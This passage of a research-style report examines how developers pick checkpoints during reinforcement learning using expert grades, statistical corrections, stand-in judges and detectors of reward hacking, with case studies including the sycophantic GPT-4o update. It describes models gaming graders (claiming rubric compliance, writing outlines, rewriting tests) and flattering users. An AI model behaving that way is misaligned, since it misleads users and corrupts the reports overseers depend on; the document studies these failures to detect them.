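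A second experiment showed the same pattern. Chang and colleagues planned the analysis before training, then trained 12 new models on common-sense questions. When they chose the checkpoint with the most correct validation answers, using 1,024 validation questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.87 points. With 1,024 questions, this method beat choosing by validation loss by 1.05 points. Its gain over using the last checkpoint was 0.09 points, again too small to distinguish from zero.

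They also measured the winner's curse directly, on a set of 75 runs. They split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half, and scored it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from using the same questions to select and to evaluate.

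### Why reinforcement learning can be different

In these fine-tuning runs, the best checkpoint scored only 0.97 points higher than the last one on average, and selecting and evaluating on the same questions inflated even that small gap. By contrast, reinforcement learning against an exploitable grader can keep rewarding answers that earn false credit until the last checkpoint is one of the worst.

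*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run, in which a model with 4 billion parameters answered questions by searching for documents. The reward summed separate terms for a correct answer, use of evidence and efficient searching, so the model could earn reward for looking diligent even when its answer was wrong. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of the losses in earlier sections were larger, at more than 20 points.

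Noise of 2 points is too small to hide a 20-point decline, so in such a run, choosing a checkpoint by expert score almost always beats keeping the last one, even if the choice misses the exact peak. The fine-tuning result matters more for runs that level off, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader. A developer could therefore start with a small batch of expert grades to check whether the last checkpoint is far below an earlier one. If it isn't, paying for enough grades to find the exact peak may gain almost nothing.

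### Reversals on small evaluations

A small evaluation also gave misleading scores for Verma's search agent. The team chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per benchmark. At step 750, the chosen version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of questions from search-engine users. On 500 questions per benchmark, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%.

With 36 questions, the drop on TriviaQA is only four answers. The 95% margin of error is about 16 points at that size, compared with 4.4 points for 500 questions. Neighbouring checkpoints changed rank on the larger evaluation, but the version that had ranked first in its family stayed first. Choosing by the small evaluation therefore led to the right version, but that version's score was far too high.

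Some of the drop may have other causes. The same model averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in a later one, though both used 500 questions per benchmark. Verma lists possible reasons, including different questions and different answer-extraction code, and treats the discrepancy as unresolved. A larger sample doesn't correct for changes in procedure between evaluations.

The selection rule matters too when developers compare training methods. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared four ways of deciding where a model should branch its reasoning during reinforcement learning, with three models and two subjects. It evaluated each of the 24 runs every 20 steps and reported the results under three rules:

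- the one checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks;
- the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so that one row can combine scores from three different models;
- the checkpoint at a fixed step, the same for every method in the group.

Choosing a checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average score by 0.52 points over the best single checkpoint. Compared with the fixed step, it raised the older methods' scores by 1.98 points and the new methods' by 1.71, so this choice did not create the new methods' advantage. One of the new methods led in mathematics for all three models under every rule. However, several methods separated by less than a point changed order between rules. On one model, the two new methods scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2 at the fixed step.

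These differences combine real gains from selection with inflated scores, because the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose checkpoints and report results. Unlike the half-and-half test by Chang and colleagues, the comparison can't separate the two. It does show that a lead of less than a point may depend on which selection rule the researchers used.

### Remedies and their costs

Fresh expert grades are the most reliable way to correct the score. After choosing a checkpoint, the developer has experts grade its answers to new prompts, along with answers from a fallback such as the starting model. With 100 new prompts, this takes 200 grades, and the new score has a standard error of about 2.5 points under the last section's assumptions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and current instructions on 64 new items removed the average bias in the reported gain. The typical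 error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still as large as many of the gains.

The developer should decide beforehand what to do if the result is disappointing. Trying the runner-up, then the next checkpoint, until one does well turns the new prompts into another selection set, so the winner's curse applies again.

Setting aside part of a fixed grading budget for confirmation can also make the choice worse. Hu and Tang tested a method that chose a change using half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The resulting systems ended 1.6 points below those that kept every apparent improvement, though the difference could have been due to chance.

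Repeated splitting makes fuller use of the same grades. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the list of candidates, then divide the evaluation items many times. In each division, one part sets a weight for every candidate and the other part scores the weighted mixture. The average over all divisions estimates how well the selection rule performs, not the score of the model that ships. In their main experiments, a candidate with a score of 0.70 gets only about 10% more weight than one with 0.60, so the estimate is close to a plain average of the candidates' scores. A developer who intends to ship the top scorer would need weights that favor high scores much more strongly, and the theory doesn't cover a strict choice of the highest score without further conditions.

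A developer can also estimate the overstatement from the existing grades. The method in *SOTA or Luck?*, by Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, would work like this with 300 graded prompts:

1. Draw 169 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and find the leading checkpoint on them.
2. Subtract that checkpoint's score on all 300 prompts from its score on the draw.
3. Average this difference over several thousand draws and multiply by $\sqrt{169/300}$, or 0.75.

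The result is the amount to subtract from the winner's score. The draws are smaller than the full set because the usual full-size draws can fail when candidates are nearly tied. A test on 14 benchmarks used half of the tasks to choose the leader and the other half to check its score. The correction reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It requires only computing time, but it doesn't change which checkpoint is chosen.

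The shrinkage formula takes just as little effort, though nine checkpoints give only a rough estimate of $s^2$. It also works badly after a collapse. A few very low late scores make $s^2$ large, so the formula hardly shrinks the leading scores, even if they differ only by chance. Shrinking toward a fitted curve, or leaving out the collapsed checkpoints, avoids this.

Grading fewer checkpoints with the same total expert effort makes each score more accurate and improves the choice among the checkpoints graded. With three checkpoints instead of nine, the standard error falls from 2 points to 1.15. If the checkpoints are equally good, the amount by which the top score overstates quality falls from 3 points to 1. However, the best checkpoint may not be among the three. That risk is small when quality changes slowly, but large when a habit can spread through most of the answers in 20 steps.

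Smoothing uses the order of the checkpoints, which the other corrections ignore. Averaging each score with its two neighbours reduces the standard error from 2 points to 1.15, but it also flattens real peaks. If a checkpoint is truly 6 points better than both neighbours, its average comes out 4 points too low. Fitting a quadratic to nine equally spaced checkpoints reduces the standard error to about 1.0 in the middle of the run and 1.6 at either end, provided the true curve is quadratic. If performance suddenly collapses, the fitted curve may put the peak in the wrong place. It's safer to use the curve to pick a region and then grade the checkpoints there.

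Another rule takes the earliest checkpoint whose score is within one standard error of the best. Statisticians use a similar rule to prefer simple models. The argument for it here is that an earlier checkpoint has had less training against the grader and less chance to learn habits that the experts' sample missed. The rule doesn't make the reported score unbiased, and it can give up real improvement when the grades are noisy. On the HealthBench scores given earlier for Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the rule picks step 300 and loses 0.2 points if the standard error is 1 point, but picks step 200 and loses 1.6 points if it is 2. When all checkpoints answer the same prompts, the relevant standard error is that of the difference between two checkpoints.

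Fixing the rule before seeing any grades requires no extra grading. A developer who can choose afterwards between two expert panels, three ways of averaging and several subsets of prompts has many more chances to find a checkpoint that scores well by luck than the number of checkpoints suggests. The written rule should name the candidates, prompts, score, tie-break and fallback. It won't cover every problem, such as a checkpoint that scores well but has an obvious new fault. The developer can still reject that checkpoint, as long as the report includes the original choice and the reason for overriding it.

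### Using the same expert set for many runs

Good expert prompts and rubrics are expensive, so developers will want to reuse them. Each new checkpoint still needs new grades, but quirks in the choice of prompts carry over from run to run. If developers keep the changes to the training setup that score best on those prompts, the setup gradually fits the quirks.

Hu and Tang measured how quickly repeated selection can inflate a score. In their main experiment, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions in each round and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. They then compared the final version's score on that set with its accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the fixed set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On one task, the 16-item score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell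 slightly. A developer who adjusts a training run a few times makes far fewer choices than these systems did, so the inflation should build up more slowly.

Reusing the same test items has one advantage when deciding whether a new model should replace the current one. If the current model won partly by luck, its old score is too high, and a replacement has to beat that inflated score. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) turns this into a test for pass-or-fail scores. The test counts the items on which the new model fixes an error and those on which it introduces one. The new model passes if fair coin flips would produce at least that many fixes no more than 5% of the time. It passes with 15 fixes and 5 new errors, where the chance is 2.1%, but not with 14 and 6, where the chance is 5.8%.

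Reusing the old set also saves grades, since the current model already has scores on it. If the old set is large enough, 256 new grades give 256 comparisons, instead of the 128 from a fresh set, where both models need grading. Chen and Li proved that the test keeps its 5% limit on false upgrades despite the reuse. Their proof requires that the developer fixed the recipe for the new model without looking at the old set's results, so it doesn't apply if the developer read the expert grades and then changed the rubric or the training settings. The inflated old score also makes real improvements harder to detect, and in their two main experiments the reused set did not lead to better decisions than a fresh set with the same number of new grades.

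The same cached grades would mislead a halting rule, where the inflated old score makes a healthy run appear to decline.

A practical compromise is to reuse most of the prompts for selection, replace some after each run, and hold back a separate set to test the model that will ship. Experts have to write rubrics for the new prompts, and replacing prompts may not improve the choices. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new items every round, the final gain was no higher. The held-back set matters more for measuring how good the shipped model is.

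### Selecting on a signal compared with training on it

Choosing checkpoints by expert score is a form of optimization, but it creates far less pressure to exploit that score than training on it does. Choosing one of nine checkpoints passes at most $\log_2 9$, or 3.2 bits, of information from the expert grades into the final model. Choosing one of 180 checkpoints, nine from each of twenty runs, raises the limit to only 7.5 bits. Training uses thousands of rewards to change the model's behaviour directly.

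*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes a related argument with an example. Suppose 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and passing takes only a small change, the chance may stay near 10%, because training can remove the signs of misalignment without fixing it.

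The advantage depends on the candidates and the test. In the essay's example, if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, selection raises the chance of picking an aligned model to only 2%. Commenters add that training methods tend to succeed or fail together, and checkpoints from one run are even more closely related. If a habit that both the grader and the experts rate highly is widespread by step 200, every later checkpoint probably has it, and selecting among them won't remove it.

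A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the sharp division between training signals and validation signals. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and that some signals are more useful in training while others are better kept for validation. This fits the arithmetic experiment in the last section, where checking answers during training helped far more than checking saved checkpoints afterwards. A developer with enough expert time can use some grades to repair the reward and keep others out of training. The choice of checkpoint should rest on the held-out grades, because grades that have shaped the reward are no longer an independent check on the model.

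## Can cheaper signals stand in for expert grades?

Developers can use cheaper signals to decide when expert grades are worth buying, but not yet to replace those grades. Researchers have tried grades from stronger models, the trained model's own probabilities, searches of the training logs, and forecasts made before the run, and each tracked something useful. But almost nobody has compared these signals with human experts on answers from late in a run, where the training grader is least trustworthy. Most of the signals also can't detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

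### Stand-in panels

The most direct substitute for expert grades is a panel of stronger models that apply the same rubric. The three frontier models that Mahmoud and colleagues used agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other, with macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3.

Combining the three models' verdicts didn't help. Requiring all three to reject a criterion scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, slightly below the best single model. On the starting model's answers, each model matched the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts, so the second and third add little independent information.

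Measured against experts on the same test, the strong training grader did about as well as the panel used to check it in the strong runs. Their close agreement in those runs could mean that both were right or that both made the same mistakes.

The test is also weak evidence about later checkpoints. Its answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and its prompts and rubrics differed from those used in training. By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the model's answers were about four times as long as at the start, and it had been trained to earn credit from a grader. The panel may make different mistakes on such answers, and even a small change in its bias would matter. The score it gave the model fell 1.9 points between steps 250 and 450 of that run. The true fall would be about twice as large if the panel had become 2 points more lenient over those steps, and there would have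 been no fall if it had become 2 points stricter.

The panel may share the training grader's weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues used models to sort 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a criterion that the grader had newly credited. In 36% of them the answer met only part of a compound criterion, in 35% the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something related but too vague. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same, so frontier models probably make them too, though less often. These counts can't show whether the panel shares the grader's weaknesses, because they include only errors that the panel caught.

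One study did check a model's grades on answers from training. For CHERRL, Wang and colleagues had two of their own team grade outputs from 24 training steps, using the same rubrics as the model that served as the unbiased grader. The average absolute difference between their grades and the model's was 9.5 points out of 100. That average doesn't show whether the model mostly graded too high or too low, or whether the differences grew during training.

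A developer can check for such growth by having experts grade answers from an early and a late checkpoint, then comparing the panel's average error on each. If the error has a standard deviation of 15 points across answers, grading 100 answers from each checkpoint measures the change in average error with a standard error of about 2 points. That is precise enough to detect that the panel is missing a 10-point decline, but not a 2-point decline.

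### Judges from the training grader's family

A stand-in judge is riskier when it comes from the same family as the training grader. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model called Doubao-mini supplied the training rewards. Three other models then scored the 4-billion-parameter model on physician-written criteria that training had not used (the exact sets of prompts differed slightly):

| Judge | Same family as the training grader? | Starting model | Trained model | Share of score lost |
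|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | Yes | 78.0 | 69.8 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | No | 54.1 | 26.0 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | No | 33.7 | 14.4 | 57% |

The judges' score levels differ so much that one judge's score can't be compared with another's. But the model's score fell by more than half under both outside judges and by about a tenth under the related judge. On the kind of criteria that training optimized, the model gained 17.7 points under the related judge and 5.5 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

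This difference could have changed what a developer shipped. One version of the repaired reward gave partial credit for each group of criteria. Doubao-lite scored the model trained with it at 78.7 on the physicians' criteria, about level with the starting model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored it at 36.3, almost 18 points below the starting model. A developer who used only Doubao-lite, the related judge, would have seen a large gain in coverage and no harm.

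Answer length may be part of the reason. In one run that halved the length limit, coverage dropped by 2.8 points according to Doubao-lite but only 0.7 according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Doubao-lite may also be a less capable judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model family.

Outside judges can also be unreliable. On HealthBench answers that physicians had already labelled, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with them was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. On the criteria about complex responses, it was 0.45, compared with 0.57 for physicians. Its verdict can also depend on what it is asked. In the blind science comparisons described earlier, it nearly always preferred the trained model. When it judged the two models' answers to the same prompts on four criteria, the trained model scored 12 to 13 points lower, mostly because of repetition and unnecessary material. A developer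 therefore has to decide how much brevity matters before using such a judge to detect a decline.

### The model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no outside grader. They call it the self-internalization gap, or self-gap, and it is unrelated to the gap between grader and expert scores. The calculation has four steps at each checkpoint:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have the model write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
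2. With the rubric still in view, calculate the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of those answers.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same text, given only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first average from the second, and average the result over all 3,000 answers.

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{prompt only}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

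If the average log-probability is −0.60 with the rubric and −0.75 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.15, so a typical token is about 14% less likely without the rubric. $\Delta$ rises toward zero if training teaches the model to write without the rubric what it would have written with it.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric in view are good. In the two runs with the weak grader, the panel scored them between 75 and 83 in medicine and between 65 and 69 in science, always at least 32 points above the model's ordinary answers. Even the starting model did better with the rubric in view than any trained checkpoint did without it. The self-gap therefore measures the distance to a nearly fixed target that is good by the rubric's standards, and a model gets no closer to that target by learning phrases that merely fool the grader.

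In all four main runs, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. In the medical runs with the weak grader, picking the checkpoint with the best $\Delta$ would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel score at any of the three model sizes, compared with up to 1.81 for picking by grader score. Measuring $\Delta$ also takes relatively few extra answers, at 3,000 per checkpoint or about 60,000 for the main medical run, compared with roughly a million the model wrote during training.

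Any two measures that rise through most of a run will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. A harder test is whether the two measures peak at the same step. For the largest model, $\Delta$ peaked 75 steps before the panel's score, but the score changed so little over those steps that the difference hardly mattered. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so nobody knows how often the peaks would match across repeated runs.

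The other weakness is that the panel applied the same rubric that defined the target. If the rubric is flawed, both measures can improve while the answers get worse. In the medical run with the strong grader, $\Delta$ kept rising even though judges without the rubric mostly preferred the starting model.

The self-gap would also be misleading if the model learned to ignore the rubric in its instructions, because that alone would make the two sets of probabilities converge. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the two weak-grader runs by having the panel grade rubric-guided answers at ten checkpoints. A developer would need to repeat that check, so using the self-gap still requires some outside grading.

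### Searching the training logs

Training logs can hold the prompts, answers and scores from every step. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches these logs for signs of reward hacking, and tested it on CHERRL runs in which they had planted a known bias. The agent could see the rubrics and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the bias. It compares early and late answers, identifies a possible habit in them, writes short programs to count how often it appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

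The next table compares its dates with the onset that Wang and colleagues calculated from the hidden scores. The last column is for a simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately.

| Task and planted habit | Calculated onset (range) | Search agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
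| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent's date was inside the range in four runs and 5 or 6 steps early in the other two. Each search cost about five cents. The simple monitor missed three runs, and showing it the scores didn't help. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer, and the habit becomes obvious only when the same line appears in most of the later answers.

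The agent's explanations were less reliable than its dates. It described the blessing phrases as "meta-commentary padding", and it reported one of the word habits as growing length, even though the evidence it cited included the right phrase. Someone should therefore read the examples it cites before asking experts to look for a particular fault.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent only on six runs in which a habit spread. They did not test it on the two CHERRL runs in which the model never exploited the bias, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The agent also read complete logs after training had ended. During a live run, it would have to recognize a habit before it spread to most of the answers. In ordinary runs, much of the false credit goes to answers that satisfy half of a criterion, which are harder to count than planted phrases and formats.

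### Text markers

Once someone has identified a habit, a keyword search can check every answer for it with almost no effort. In *OPD Before RL*, one model learned to claim that its answers met the rubric. Wang and colleagues searched for mentions of the rubric and for claims about an answer's own correctness, structure or length. By step 600, the search flagged 75.2% of this model's answers and 1.7% of answers from the model prepared the other way.

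Regrading only the flagged answers under stricter instructions produced the 43-point drop described earlier. Checking the grader's quotations against the answers accounted for only about 2 of those points. The search doesn't have to detect hacking precisely, because it only selects answers for closer grading.

A marker designed for one trick can miss another. In another run, Wang and colleagues changed the instructions for the model that wrote the example answers, and reinforcement learning then produced outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the model told the reader to provide an explanation and a quantitative example but supplied neither, and the grader gave it 30 out of 30. A search for claims of compliance would not reliably find such outlines, so Wang and colleagues wrote a new rule that flags answers with at least five bullet points starting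 with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of answers, and stricter grading lowered the average score from 67.7 to 36.2. The rule can also flag good step-by-step advice. If such rules flag almost no answers, the tricks they cover are rare, but the model may be using others.

### Forecasts before training

SimHack, the simulator by Deng and colleagues, predicts before a coding run begins when at least half of the model's answers will be hacks. For each training prompt, it stores the probability that the model's answer will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts them according to which answers earned the most reward. It uses a few real runs to estimate how much rewarding a hack on one prompt makes hacks more likely on others. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution for the step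 at which hacks reach half of the answers.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict eight new training setups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predicted median was off by 11.3%, and its ranking of the setups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Predicting from five real runs of each setup was less accurate on both measures, with a correlation of 0.67. The simulator also helped choose four orderings of the training prompts, which in real runs delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings.

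SimHack requires earlier runs on the same pool of prompts and a detector that labels every answer. In coding, a program can check whether the model rewrote the tests. Rubric-based training has no equivalent check, except markers for tricks someone has already noticed. Quality can also peak well before half the answers are hacks, so a forecast of when that will happen may not help protect it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made a forecast for language models that grade mathematics answers against a reference. They predicted which flaw in the grader a model would exploit first, using a quantity they call exposure:

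$$\text{exposure} = \text{answers per step} \times \text{share showing the pattern} \times \text{share the grader accepts}$$

Suppose the model writes 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the grader 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and fools it 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The model will probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the grader is more vulnerable to the second.

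Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs did it first exploit the pattern that most often fooled the grader. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established within the 300 steps of these runs.

Lyu and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model to produce these patterns, which made them far more common than normal. The original model produced them in 19 of 174,760 answers, and the runs without added patterns showed no exploitation. The forecast also covers only the first exploit, and in several runs another pattern that the grader accepted more readily later became dominant.

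For a rubric run, the same calculation could at least help a developer choose which habits to count. The developer would measure how often each suspicious habit appears in the starting model's answers and how often the grader rewards it, then write markers for the habits with the highest exposure.

### Deciding when to buy expert grades

A developer can use signals that don't require experts to decide when to ask for expert grades, then use those grades to decide whether to stop training. The developer calculates the self-gap and the marker counts at every checkpoint, has a panel from outside the training grader's family grade a sample, and runs the log search from time to time. If the self-gap stalls, a marker becomes common, the panel's score falls or the search finds a new habit, experts compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one.

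The developer can make the signals sensitive if an alarm only prompts more grading. If four signals each give a false alarm in 10% of healthy runs, independently of one another, at least one will go off in 34% of them. That rate would be too high if an alarm ended the run.

Experts should also grade some batches on a fixed schedule, even when no signal has triggered an alarm. The panel and the self-gap depend on the rubric, and the markers depend on known tricks, so the signals may never detect a fault that neither the rubric nor the known tricks cover. The scheduled batches should use randomly chosen answers and include an overall grade, so that they can reveal faults in the rubric and show whether the panel's bias is changing.

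Nobody has tested this whole arrangement, and the evidence for its parts comes from a few runs. The best support is that the self-gap peaked at about the same time as the panel's score in all six runs where Mahmoud and colleagues compared them, including runs in which the grader score gave no warning. In their main medical run with the weak grader, both peaked at step 250. A rule to request expert grades after three checkpoints without a new high in the self-gap would have triggered by step 325.

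At that point, the panel's score was only about a point below its peak. Under the earlier assumptions, experts would need about 4,900 prompts to detect a difference that small, so they probably couldn't have confirmed the decline. The developer could have let the run finish and chosen a checkpoint afterwards. The arrangement would help much more in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, where experts could have confirmed the decline with about a dozen prompts once most of it had happened.

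## How have developers and researchers chosen checkpoints in practice?

Developers have mostly used automatic scores to choose among models and asked people to judge only the few that did well. The cases below come mainly from accounts by OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. None describes a developer stopping a reinforcement learning run because human experts' grades of its outputs had fallen. In one case, OpenAI released a finished model despite its own testers' doubts because the other evidence looked good, then withdrew it within days.

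### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, describes an early version of this practice. Contractors ranked several answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict their rankings. The developers used the reward model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning and also to choose models trained without reinforcement learning.

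The developers used the reward-model score to choose their final supervised fine-tuned models. If they had relied on validation loss, they would have stopped after one pass through the data. But further passes kept improving both the reward-model score and human ratings, so they trained for 16. They also used the score to choose a baseline checkpoint of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of language tasks. Its score levelled off after about 400,000 training examples, and the highest-scoring checkpoint came at 896,000.

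The reward model's score was a reasonable measure of these models' quality because none of them had learned to exploit the reward model. The reinforcement learning models had trained against it, so a high score was weaker evidence of their quality. OpenAI fixed the length of those runs at 256,000 answers (500 batches of 512) and had people compare the finished models.

The reward model also reflected different priorities from the final evaluation. OpenAI asked contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Even a reward model that predicted the training labels perfectly could therefore have favoured a checkpoint that did worse in the final evaluation.

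### Llama 2

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in five rounds, using new human preference data along the way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the developers compared several variants in each round by their scores from the latest reward models, which was faster and cheaper than asking people. They then had people evaluate the major versions.

Meta's developers knew that a score can become less reliable once it is a target, so they checked it in several ways. Three annotators rated a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched the ratings well. The developers also scored the models with a second, more general reward model trained on a range of public preference datasets. If the main score had kept rising while the second fell, they would have had reason to distrust the main score. They saw no such divergence and suggested that repeatedly updating the models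 might have helped prevent it, which would fit Gao and colleagues' prediction about fresh labels.

A second reward model can detect some over-optimization. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, improvements on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. But a second reward model can't reveal a bias it shares with the first.

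Meta's last check came closer to having people grade successive checkpoints. In the next round of annotation, people compared answers from the new model and its predecessor on new prompts, at no extra cost to the developers. A developer who already collects preference data could do the same with two checkpoints from one run. The annotators would need the right expertise, though, because general annotators might miss a wrong dose or a misapplied law.

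People reading the answers also noticed that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems, although the models were improving overall. In each round up to then, the developers had fine-tuned the model only on the best answers from the previous round. They then added the best answers from all earlier rounds, which largely fixed the problem. Going back to the second version would have restored the model's ability to rhyme but lost the other improvements.

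Llama 2 did better against ChatGPT when models judged the responses than when people did. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons, and its win rate was higher still with Meta's own reward models. In the human evaluation, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts differed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The human raters also agreed less with each other when two models had similar win rates. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually very similar, so they are especially hard for people to rank.

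For the final stage of reinforcement learning, Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. The paper's description of this rule doesn't give a score or threshold. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its run lasted about 18 to 37 hours. People would have had to grade quickly to influence when the run stopped.

### DeepSeek-R1

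DeepSeek limited how long it trained with an unreliable reward, rather than trying to detect when the reward had stopped working. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning. Rules and programs could check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, but general requests needed reward models trained on preferences. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that training longer with these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

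As evidence, they show a run in which the score from the helpfulness reward model rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, fell. Codeforces works like a gold reward here because test cases can check the solutions. Codeforces scores could show that training was damaging the model's reasoning, but not whether its answers to general requests were also getting worse.

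The table compares the model before and after the whole second stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, difficult user requests | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 |

The model improved a great deal on general requests and didn't lose its programming ability. However, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than human raters, judged the first two benchmarks. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the last 400 steps, so Codeforces performance could have risen for 1,300 steps and then slipped a little once the preference rewards began.

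A fixed limit is easy to apply and needs no expert grades during the run, but other developers can't simply copy the figure of 400. Guo and colleagues regard the lack of a robust reward model for such tasks as an open problem. Until such a model exists, they create supervised data through human annotation and limit reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps.

The model sometimes mixed languages while reasoning, so they also added a reward for staying in one language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark, but they accepted the loss because people found the output easier to read.

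### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example from Lambert, a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

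OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI tests many adjustments to training separately, then combines them into one updated model. This update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

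Before release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and safety, and ran an A/B test with a small number of users to compare how people responded to two versions. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new model. Experienced staff also talked to it in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems.

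OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions alone, but released it because the trial users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

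OpenAI also promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It didn't specify how many experts would have to object to block a launch, how many conversations they should read or how serious the problem would have to be. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release, and publish the known limitations of each update.

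### What the GPT-4o case says about expert warnings

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The outcome supports this criticism. But in its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had found earlier models slightly off when nothing was seriously wrong. If such remarks are common, rejecting every model that drew one would block many good updates. The testers' warning was a strong reason to investigate, even if it wasn't enough to reject the model.

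The trial users' approval was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had used those ratings as a reward when training this update. The test therefore partly measured something the model had been trained to increase, which makes agreement between the reward and the test less reassuring. Using a judge from the same model family as the training grader creates a similar problem.

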